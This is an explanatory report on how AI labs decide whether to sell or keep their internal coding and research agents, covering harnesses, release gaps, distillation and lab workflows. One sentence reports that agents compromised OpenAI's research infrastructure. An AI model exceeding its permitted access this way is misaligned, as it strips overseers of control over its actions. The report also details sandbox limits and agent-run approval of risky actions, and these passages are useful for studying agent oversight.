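# Do AI Labs Sell or Keep the Coding and Research Agents They Use Themselves?

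## What does a lab have to decide to keep or sell?

AI labs are companies that train their own large AI models. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Both also build coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input. Their own staff use these agents all day in their work, which includes AI research. A research agent is an agent that does some of that research, such as designing, running or analysing experiments.

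Some of these agents are for sale. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code, a coding agent that its own engineers and researchers use. This is a little surprising, because competitors might buy these agents, and an agent that helps one lab finish its next model sooner would do much the same for another. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour. A lab that could automate their work might gain far more from using its best systems than from selling access to them, and it would have good reason to keep those systems from competitors altogether.

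Part of the explanation is that a lab can sell one component of an agent, give another away and keep the rest.

### How an agent works

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model can continue a text in a useful way. It processes text as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Software turns the user's text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. Engineers call this inference, and labs usually charge for it by the token. On its own, a model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a program.

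The harness is the software around the model that makes up for this. It gives the model tools, such as a command line or a file editor, handles memory and permissions, and runs the loop in which the model acts. The model and harness together make an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing both together.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's family of coding agents. The harness combines the user's request with some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives an answer without requesting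 a tool. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and one of the tools in Codex only updates the plan for the task.

In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Nobody scripted this sequence. Each result goes into the prompt and shapes the next step, so if the second test run produces a new error, the agent starts working on that error.

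A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so when a session runs long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can disappear when this happens.

### What makes a research agent different

A research agent runs the same loop as a coding agent, but on a kind of task where success is harder to judge. A coding agent can usually find out whether it has succeeded by running tests. In research, somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running, and even a clean result can be misleading.

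*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its own models, describes a project that shows the loop in research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

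OpenAI distinguishes two grades of research agent by how much direction they need. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a "research intern" as a system that can complete clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building one. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

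It would be wrong to picture the research agent as a separate machine in a locked room. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by type of work, the agents turned up in every phase, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, although high-level planning made up only a tiny share of their output. These were coding agents doing research chores: writing experiment code, watching training runs, sorting out technical trouble. A lab that sells a good coding agent has therefore already sold a fair part of a research agent, whatever name is on the product. (The name causes some confusion of its own. Companies also use "research agent" for a product that searches for information and writes up an answer, which is a much more ordinary thing to sell.)

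### Four parts, four decisions

An agent used inside a lab consists of a model, a harness, connections to the lab's code, data and computers, and a computing budget.

**The model.** Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI normally don't receive the weights of the main models. They send prompts to a server and pay by the token. A lab can therefore sell the use of a model while keeping the model itself, and it can choose to offer customers an older model than its staff use. A chart in Anthropic's account gives separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. The time between two such dates is the release gap. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on AI rose sharply in late July 2026, and the programmer Willison's (2026) best guess is that employees had just got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

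Staff may also have a different version of the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Customers get a version that is trained to refuse harmful requests and has filters around it.

**The harness** is ordinary software, so a lab can publish it. OpenAI has published the Codex harness. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) announced the release of its coding agent's harness, which users can compile and run with a model on their own machines. The newsletter writer rickhigh, in *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, says the Chinese lab DeepSeek has done the same. Anthropic is more guarded. Its kit for building agents can use Claude models only through paid access.

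A lab may be able to give away a harness without giving away what makes it valuable. Bonamy and Choi (2026), in *Codex as a platform*, report that changes in harness design raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents have to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. The model also used a sixth as many output tokens. Rickhigh objects that the free code does not contain the improvement, which came from two settings on OpenAI's paid service. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning from step to step, and the other condenses the history.

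The objection looks right, at least for condensing the history. Bolin explains that Codex now sends the history to OpenAI's servers, which return a shortened version with an encrypted part that only those servers can decrypt. An early version of Codex used only a plain written summary, a feature anyone could build. So even the harness has a part that OpenAI rents out instead of giving away.

**The connections** link the agent to the lab's private code, documents, data and machines. OpenAI has an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. According to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), the company built it from tools it sells to everyone, including Codex and a GPT-5 model. The agent itself is not for sale. Its value comes from its access to 70,000 datasets, the company's internal messages and documents, and a stored memory of past corrections.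 In one example, the agent spent more than 22 minutes on a question about daily users without that memory, and needed 1 minute and 22 seconds with it.

Connections to internal systems matter at least as much in research. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. A customer with the same model and harness could not have done this because it has no access to Anthropic's cluster. But a rival lab can connect an agent to its own cluster, so keeping connections private protects a lab's secrets but does much less to stop a competitor from getting the same kind of help.

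One thing a lab must decide to keep or sell is the agent's computing budget, which covers both running the model and any experiments the agent starts. Running the model takes a lot of computing power in long sessions because Codex sends the entire history with every request. The total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and only the reuse of earlier computation keeps the computing power needed to run the model closer to linear.

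OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. Outsiders can buy tokens too, but few employers would let one person spend that much.

A lab can also move computing power from one model to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models used about 85% of the freed processors.

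### Inside, outside and in between

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that made it. External deployment makes the system available to customers, partners or the public. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, when a tool exists but nobody relies on it yet. Like Stix and colleagues, they reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. That definition is too narrow for the question of keeping and selling, because a system can be in internal and external deployment at once. Engineers keep using a model after it goes on sale, and they may use it with powers no customer has, such as permission to launch training runs.

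Between a closed door and an open one there is a range of access:

- **Staff only.** OpenAI's data agent is here, and even among employees it shows each person only the data that person already had permission to see. So are the models that Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, wrote about in November.
- **Selected partners.** Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview in this way, to organisations that would use it to secure their software.
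- **The public, with restrictions.** Most commercial models sit here, behind filters and terms of use. Restrictions can also depend on where the customer is: Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a tighter variant under discussion, in which the strongest models would reach outsiders only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.
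- **The public, without restrictions.** Published harness code comes close, since anyone can copy it and change it. A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over that model as well.

A lab also decides separately whether to sell a model and whether to use it. To slow AI development, Willison proposes that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. Willison complains that Anthropic has chosen the opposite.

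### What a buyer could do with it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Labs distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but a competitor can also distill a lab's model using outputs it gets as a customer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They were after Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning as an agent, which a copy of the harness would not have given them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

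Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which in turn build better ones. The full form would need no human at any step, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI had not reached that point. The prospect still makes every release matter more, because if each model speeds up work on the next, a few months' head start with the best model could grow into a longer lead.

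Saying that a lab sells its agent can be misleading unless we specify which part, because a lab can sell the harness while keeping its newest model. On 14 August 2026, OpenAI invited developers everywhere to build products on the Codex harness. That same week, it was keeping its newest model, Astra, inside its secure research environments.

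## Which agents have labs sold, and which have they kept?

Labs now sell most of the agents they have publicly disclosed, usually after using them in-house for some time. The main exceptions are agents that would be of little use to anyone else because a lab built them around its own data and systems. Labs also hold back their newest models for a while, and sometimes give a few partners access before selling them.

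### OpenAI

Codex is the simplest case. OpenAI's researchers use it in their daily work, the public can buy it, and anyone can download the harness.

OpenAI has kept its data agent for internal use. In January 2026 Xu and colleagues called it a "custom internal-only tool (not an external offering)". More than 3,500 employees use OpenAI's data platform, and many of its tables look alike. For example, two very similar tables of users may differ in whether they include people who were not logged in. An employee who picks the wrong table gets a wrong answer that looks correct.

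A program collects information about the tables every day to help the agent pick the right one. It records how employees have used each table in past queries, what experts have written about it, and what Codex has found by reading the code that fills it. The code is especially useful because it can show what a table leaves out. When an employee asks a question, the agent looks up the relevant descriptions, writes a database query and runs it. If the result looks wrong, for instance because it has no rows, the agent looks for the mistake and tries again. OpenAI tests the agent on questions for which staff have already written a correct query, and compares the results of that query with the results of the agent's query.

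A customer would gain little from buying this agent because most of the information it uses is about OpenAI's own tables. A company can build a similar agent for its own data with the tools OpenAI sells, and Xu and colleagues explain the design in detail.

The "automated research intern" is harder to classify as sold or kept, because it is probably a level of skill that OpenAI's coding agents have reached rather than a separate system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of creating one in a livestream in October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal, it named no separate system or new product. Its evidence was about how researchers use coding agents, and the only agent it named was Codex. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco,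 2026) likewise describes the milestone as something that OpenAI's coding agents can now do.

If so, a customer who uses Codex with OpenAI's best released model already has much of the intern, though without OpenAI's unreleased models and internal systems. OpenAI's researchers also seem to use more than the standard version of Codex. OpenAI notes that their tools change so quickly that its usage figures miss some of their coding-agent use.

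### Google's AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is an agent that searches for better algorithms. It works only on problems where a computer can score the answers.

The user starts with a working program and marks the part that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The user also writes an evaluator, which is a script that runs a program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection:

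1. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes changed versions of them.
2. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
3. The new programs go into a database with their scores, and the better ones become material for the next round.

Suppose the problem is to plan delivery routes. The starting program might always drive to the nearest unvisited address, and the evaluator might measure the total distance on a hundred test maps. In one version, the model might add a step that swaps two stops whenever this shortens the route. That version scores better, so the model receives it in later rounds and can build on it.

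The results depend on the evaluator. If the script in this example does not check that the route reaches every address, the search will soon produce a program that skips some. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns of this kind of failure and adds that AlphaEvolve does not suit code whose quality only a person can judge. This makes it a narrower research agent than the ones OpenAI is aiming for, since it can speed up a training run but cannot decide which research questions are worth asking.

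Google used AlphaEvolve on its own computers first. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the early results, including a new rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, an important operation in training Google's Gemini models. This made the operation 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up only about 5% of training time. The small saving came from a single improvement, which took days of automated experiments to find, where experts would have needed weeks. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped to speed up the training of the models it relies on.

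By May 2026 Google relied on the agent, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls a "core component of our infrastructure". In two days it found better rules for managing a cache, a store of data kept for quick access. Similar work had previously taken people months. It also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips, and it cut the amount of data that Spanner, one of Google's databases, writes to storage for each request by 20%.

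Google gave outsiders access to AlphaEvolve in stages. In May 2025 it was planning early access for selected academics. It began a private preview for some Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and on 9 July 2026 Beyer (2026) announced that all Google Cloud customers could use the agent. AlphaEvolve's Borg rule had been running for over a year by May 2025, so more than two years passed between the agent's first use at Google and its general sale.

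The customer does not get a complete agent. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the database of programs and the software that writes the prompts. Google already offers these models on its business platform. The customer has to write the evaluator, and can run it on a laptop or a supercomputer. The evaluator and its test data can stay private, but customers have to provide the code they want AlphaEvolve to rewrite, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. InfoQ is therefore only partly right to present this arrangement as an advantage for companies with code they cannot share.

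Google gave no price for AlphaEvolve in its announcement. Customers who must meet certain US government security requirements, including those of the Department of Defense, have to ask Google Cloud for access. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons that let a coding agent run the whole process for the user, but these work only on Python code, and Google has tested them on only one section of code at a time. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius suggest a competitor's coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, as one option.

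Google keeps its own evaluators, which score data-centre schedules and chip circuits so that AlphaEvolve can improve them. Customers have to build evaluators for their own problems. One practitioner quoted by InfoQ thinks the good results of such systems nearly always come from well-designed environments for the model and the search.

This protects Google less in AI training, because any lab can time its own code and check that the output is still correct. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Google now sells an agent that has sped up Google's own model training and can do the same for customers. Google could hardly have kept the method to itself by the time it began selling the agent. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* had already listed three open-source systems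 of the same kind, including OpenEvolve, in November 2025.

### Anthropic

Claude Code, which Anthropic's staff used before its release in February 2025, is on sale, but Anthropic does not publish the source code of its harness. It did so once by mistake. In spring 2026 Anthropic left about 1,900 internal files in a release of Claude Code, with some 512,000 lines of code. According to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), the developer site GitHub then removed thousands of copies at Anthropic's request. (Anthropic later said that the removals had gone further than it intended, and scaled them back.)

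People who read the leaked code reported finding an unreleased agent called Kairos, which would run continuously and start tasks without being told to. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Anthropic was "on the fence" about releasing it and that most of the company's experiments are never released. So a lab may have an agent that it hasn't firmly decided whether to sell or keep.

Anthropic has also sold products based on its internal tools. PC Gamer's *Anthropic introduces Claude Code Review* reports that Anthropic modelled Code Review, released in March 2026, on the tool it runs internally. The product uses a team of agents to look for bugs in new code. The agents search in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review usually costs $15 to $25, so a customer with many small changes may find it expensive.

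Other tools have remained internal. Anthropic's agents were changing the company's code so often that Git, the standard software for tracking code changes, could no longer handle the volume. Anthropic therefore built a replacement, Scion, and a code-review tool to go with it, Antique. Both are part of the connections that Anthropic's agents need to work on its code, and neither is itself an agent.

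Anthropic does not plan to sell Scion, according to Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026). The company's reasons are that a buyer would also have to replace its systems for reviewing, searching and testing code, and that few would need to, because Anthropic uses far more tokens in its own development than other companies could realistically pay for. But Anthropic expects others to reach Git's limits within 6 to 12 months, and it wants to share Scion's design with GitHub, GitLab and open-source developers so that they can improve Git.

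These reasons are believable, since Anthropic is offering to share the ideas behind Scion. There may soon be many more tools like Scion. According to Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, seven people took five months to build Scion, Antique and about six related systems and move the company over to them. When agents make custom software this quick to build, a lab can build a tool that suits only itself, and turning that tool into a product may take more work than building it did.

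### SpaceX

SpaceX got its main coding agent by buying Cursor, which already sold a popular coding tool that worked with models from several labs. SpaceX completed the purchase in August 2026 and merged Cursor's staff into its AI division, which has been called xAI, SpaceXAI and now SpaceXSI. The two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that the model became the default in SpaceX's own coding agent, then called Grok Build.

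On 30 November 2026 SpaceX gave Cursor the name Grok Build as well. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) explains that the Cursor app kept its harness, while SpaceX's older command-line tool kept its appearance but now uses Cursor's software to coordinate its agents. SpaceX's customers are therefore probably not running the harness code it published earlier in the year.

SpaceX's developers also use the product to develop it. @IT's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) reports that small teams rebuilt the app's main window in weeks, rather than the months they had expected, with the help of a feature that lets several people and agents share a project. Customers can use the same feature, and SpaceX provides a kit for building their own agents on the same harness.

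Grok Build still lets customers choose models from Anthropic and Google, but access to OpenAI's models is less certain. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November, but extended it that day without saying for how long. The research firm IDC (2026) had reported in September that Cursor would also lose its contractual access to future OpenAI models such as Astra. A lab can therefore sell a model to the general public and still refuse to supply it for a particular competitor's product.

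### Models on loan to partners

Some outsiders get a lab's model before it goes on sale. Anthropic gave selected organisations this early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and a more recent case involved AI research on an open problem.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is a startup that does physics research with AI. On 6 November 2026 it announced that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. The conjecture implies that quantum computers are never exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random data, which rarely contains the hidden patterns that quantum computers exploit.

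Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that PSI used an unreleased Anthropic model in a harness developed by PSI's David Turturean. PSI ran this research system on its own infrastructure, though the model presumably stayed on Anthropic's servers. The system had a complete proof on the third day. AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

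PSI did not name the model at first. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, citing TechCrunch, identifies it as an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has since released. PSI waited until the release was near to publish its result, and meanwhile showed the proof to specialists.

The release gap can differ from one outsider to another. PSI was already doing original research with Fable 5.2 while most customers were still waiting for it. Anyone judging by the models on sale that autumn would have underestimated what some outsiders could do, as well as what Anthropic could do.

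PSI published the paper and the files for checking the proof under a free licence. It earns money by using its research tools to improve how data centres handle heat, electricity, water and noise. A lab with a very good agent could likewise sell work done with the agent without selling the agent itself.

### The record so far

Labs seldom publish the date on which staff first used an agent, so some of the dates below are only the latest possible ones.

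| Agent | First internal use | Who can get it now | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | By January 2026 | The public | Weights of the main models, connections to OpenAI's systems, computing budget |
| Data agent (OpenAI) | By January 2026 | OpenAI staff | Connections, including the data and the agent's memory |
| "Research intern" (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | No separate product; Codex comes closest | Unreleased models, connections, computing budget |
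| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Before February 2025 | The public, but not in China | Model weights, the harness's source code, connections such as Scion, computing budget |
| Code Review (Anthropic) | Before March 2026 | Paying customers | Model weights, the internal tool it was modelled on |
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | Before May 2024 | Google Cloud customers | Model weights, Google's evaluators and its own code |
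| Grok Build (SpaceX) | Cursor was already on sale when SpaceX bought it | The public | Connections to SpaceX's systems, computing budget |
| PSI's research system | By November 2026 | PSI, which sells work done with its tools | Harness; the model is Anthropic's and now on sale |

The big labs in the table all sell a general coding agent. They keep mainly the connections, which customers have to replace with their own, and the newest models, which usually go on sale later. The labs differ most in whether they publish the harness. OpenAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek do, but Anthropic does not.

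AlphaEvolve fits least well with the idea that labs keep the agents that help most with building AI. Google measured a saving in its own training from AlphaEvolve but still sold it, although only long after it began using the agent itself.

The table probably leaves out some agents, and the missing ones are more likely to be agents that labs have kept, because labs choose which internal tools to write about. OpenAI described its data agent partly to show what AI can do for ordinary teams. A lab has no such reason to describe an agent it keeps to stay ahead of competitors. The public learned about Kairos only because somebody at Anthropic missed a step in a software release.

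## How are the agents built into a lab's own tools?

Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI use the same tools as the staff. They take requests in the company chat, edit the shared code, run the tests, and start and watch jobs on the company's computers. Their work goes through a series of checks, and agents now do much of the checking.

Suppose a researcher notices that training runs stall whenever they save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that lets a run resume after a crash. The researcher wants an agent to find the cause, fix it and test the fix in a real run. The example is invented, but each step is based on something one or both labs have described.

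### From a request to a merged change

The researcher can type the request into Codex or Claude Code in a terminal, a window for text commands. Anthropic's staff also make many requests in Slack, the company's chat program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that works in a Slack channel and takes tasks from anyone there. Administrators decide which tools, data and code the agent can reach from each channel, and a log records what it did and who asked for it. Anthropic had used the agent for about a year when it began selling Claude Tag in June (Anthropic, 2026).

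An employee can give Claude Tag a standing instruction to fix every bug reported in a channel and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. Cat Wu told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the internal version was producing 65% of the code changes made by Anthropic's product engineers. Wu said the figure covers only that team, so it is weak evidence about the code that trains models.

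The agent then gets its own copy of the codebase. It can read all the code and any documents in the copy, and nobody has to approve its edits because they affect only the copy. In the checkpoint example, the agent might find that the training program writes its files one at a time and change it to write several at once.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that an OpenAI team has been building for internal users since August 2025. Codex has written every line of its code. For each change, Codex can start a separate copy of the whole product, with its own logs and performance measurements. All of it disappears when the task ends.

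The agent also works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own settings. Codex can write only in certain folders. It can contact websites that OpenAI expects it to need, but it must ask before contacting an unfamiliar one. OpenAI blocks some sites, such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text for others to read. Employees can't override the limits administrators set.

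Codex must request approval to act outside the sandbox, and another agent often answers the request. That agent sees the planned action and what led up to it. It can approve a low-risk action, or a riskier one if the user has given enough authority for it. Otherwise the user decides.

Some harmless commands need no approval. One of OpenAI's example rules lets Codex list the jobs on a cluster and read their logs without asking, but it does not cover commands that change a job. These were the settings in May 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and put training under much tighter restrictions.

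The agent tests its change before proposing it. If the change affects something on a screen, Lopopolo's agents start the product, click through it, and record one video of the bug and another of the fix. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code, and an automated system runs the tests again.

Such systems date from a time when people wrote the code, and they are now under strain. Emma Tang, who runs OpenAI's data infrastructure team, told the technology publication Every that pull requests to the team had risen five- to tenfold in a year. Venkat Venkataramani, who heads OpenAI's infrastructure engineering, thinks that expanding the testing system would let more code through without making it safer, and would rather have about ten different checks that each catch some of the problems.

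Automated review is one such check. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before anyone can merge them. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that Code Review, the system Anthropic now also sells, takes about 20 minutes per review on average. The agents find problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those shorter than 50. The share of pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

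Engineers mark fewer than 1% of Code Review's findings as wrong, though they can also ignore a wrong finding without marking it. In one case, an engineer changed a single line in a live service, the sort of change that usually gets quick approval. Code Review warned that the change would break the service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

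Anthropic also checked its automated reviewer against the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use Claude. The reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. This is a good result, because Anthropic's engineers had missed all of them.

But the test covered only bugs that had caused incidents on one website. A bug in training code may cause no incident and just make the model slightly worse. The figure may also be a little high, because engineers may already have tuned the reviewer on some of the bugs it found. After an incident, the Claude Code team changes its reviewer to catch the bug next time and adds the faulty code to the reviewer's tests.

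The next step is approval, and practice varies even within a lab. In March 2026 Anthropic said that approving a change was "still a human call". By July, according to Wu, changes to the outer parts of Claude Code were increasingly getting only an automated review. Human owners must still approve every change to the most critical parts, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives in every session).

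Wu's team took more than six months to get to this point. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then looked for files where the automated reviewer caught every problem, and stopped requiring human review for those.

On the OpenAI team that maintains the data agent, a separate Codex bot reviews every pull request before a person does. If a change is large or risky, the team asks more agents to investigate particular concerns, such as whether it could disrupt another system. The largest changes may go through this process again with more than a dozen agents.

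Lopopolo's team doesn't require human review, and its agents often merge their own changes. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo thinks this would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code, but with so many agents running, mistakes take little effort to correct and waiting delays a lot of work.

Anthropic's advice to customers is stricter than what some of its own engineers do. In a guide to automated review, Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the number a change needs. It recommends giving every part of the code a human owner, requiring that person's approval, and keeping the owner's login details away from agents.

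A careful lab would probably want a human owner to approve the checkpoint fix, because a mistake could ruin the saved copies of an expensive run. After the owner approves it, the researcher or the agent merges it into the shared code, and later training runs use it.

### Starting and watching a training run

The researcher now wants to try the fix in a real run. The agent can also choose the settings, get a share of the processors and start the job, then read the logs and measurements as it runs.

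In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when researchers asked them to monitor a training run, but in only 35% when researchers asked them to launch one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's estimates that agents succeeded with 72% of technical questions but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models.

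An agent's work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Such mistakes matter more when an agent launches a run than when it monitors one, because a run with a wrong setting can use a lot of computing power before anyone notices.

OpenAI says people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, but it does not say whether anyone has to approve each small experiment. Agents have helped with important runs since at least early 2026, when OpenAI used Codex to monitor and debug the training of GPT-5.3-Codex.

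The best example of what an agent can do with fuller access to a cluster comes from Anthropic, where training jobs started crashing after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, with little other guidance.

A training job starts with many settings, and any of them might have clashed with the upgrade. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and narrowed the problem down to one obscure debugging flag. It then used the flag to reproduce the crash reliably and confirmed a fix.

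This took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days, though nobody solved the same problem by hand for comparison. The estimate is easy to believe because the method is ordinary but takes a lot of patience, and an agent can start the next test as soon as the last one ends.

Claude needed more than permission to read. Under only the rule in OpenAI's example, it could have read the logs and perhaps suspected the flag, but it would have had to ask before running a test. Anthropic does not say who approved the fix for the rest of the jobs.

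### Repairs and technical help

Agents also do maintenance that people had put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer in an API, an interface through which programs send requests to a service. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would have done otherwise, because fixing other people's bugs is slow and means learning a lot of unfamiliar code. Anthropic therefore gained a more reliable service rather than saving four years of labour.

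At OpenAI, agents now give researchers some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were not working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its office hours to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also post fewer questions each day in one of the main internal technical support channels. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel where people answer them.

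Better infrastructure could also explain some of the fall in questions, because researchers would have less to ask about. But over the same period, the researchers who run experiments were each running more of them, which would normally lead to more questions. Given this and what OpenAI's staff say about the agents, the agents are probably answering many of the questions.

In one of Every's stories, an agent on a researcher's laptop posted in Slack one night about a failed data export. The researcher and James Katz, the engineer on call, were both asleep. The agent already had access to the systems involved, so it kept investigating while it waited for a reply. By morning the researcher had the data, and nobody on Katz's team had needed to help.

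Agents have reduced the work of the people who help researchers with experiments, but they have created more for Tang's team, which looks after OpenAI's data systems. People with no technical background can now use agents to write programs that depend on those systems. When such a program breaks, its author often can't explain it, and Tang's engineers have to fix it. The engineers still get so many questions that they have built a bot to answer some of them.

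### How the in-house set-up differs from the product

A new customer can connect an agent to a codebase in an afternoon, but that doesn't give the agent the reasons behind the code. Lopopolo's team spent much of its time on this problem. Its first attempt, one long file of instructions for Codex, worked badly because the file took up space in the context window needed for the task and soon went out of date.

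The team now uses a file of about 100 lines that tells Codex where to find more information. The design documents and plans are stored with the code in the repository, and Codex opens them as needed. Software checks that the documents are current and correctly linked. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

Codex can't use a decision that engineers make in a chat unless it is also written down in the repository, so the team records such decisions there. The team also writes the error messages from its automated checks for agents to read, so each message includes how to fix the problem as well as what is wrong.

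Codex tends to copy the patterns it finds in existing code, including the bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up its code. They have since written their standards down as rules, and agents regularly search the code for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of the repairs in less than a minute.

Anthropic's agents get some of their information by reading the company's conversations. Before the talk with Willison, the Claude Code team asked Claude Tag when the Fable model was coming out, and the agent searched Slack for what colleagues had said. This works well at Anthropic because so much discussion happens in channels that everyone can read. A company that prefers private channels would get less from the same product.

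Private data can matter even more than documentation. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how the researcher Aidan McLaughlin wanted to know whether a large training dataset contained a certain pattern, and asked Codex for a website that would display the data. In about an hour, Codex built a site with summaries of each type of data and links to the individual records, a job that would normally have taken weeks.

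The site showed that the pattern was common, and the team then developed new training techniques based on it. OpenAI has not revealed what the pattern was. The software is ordinary, so any customer can ask Codex for a similar site, but the discovery depended on OpenAI's dataset and on a researcher who knew what to look for. Xu and colleagues' data agent also depends on private data.

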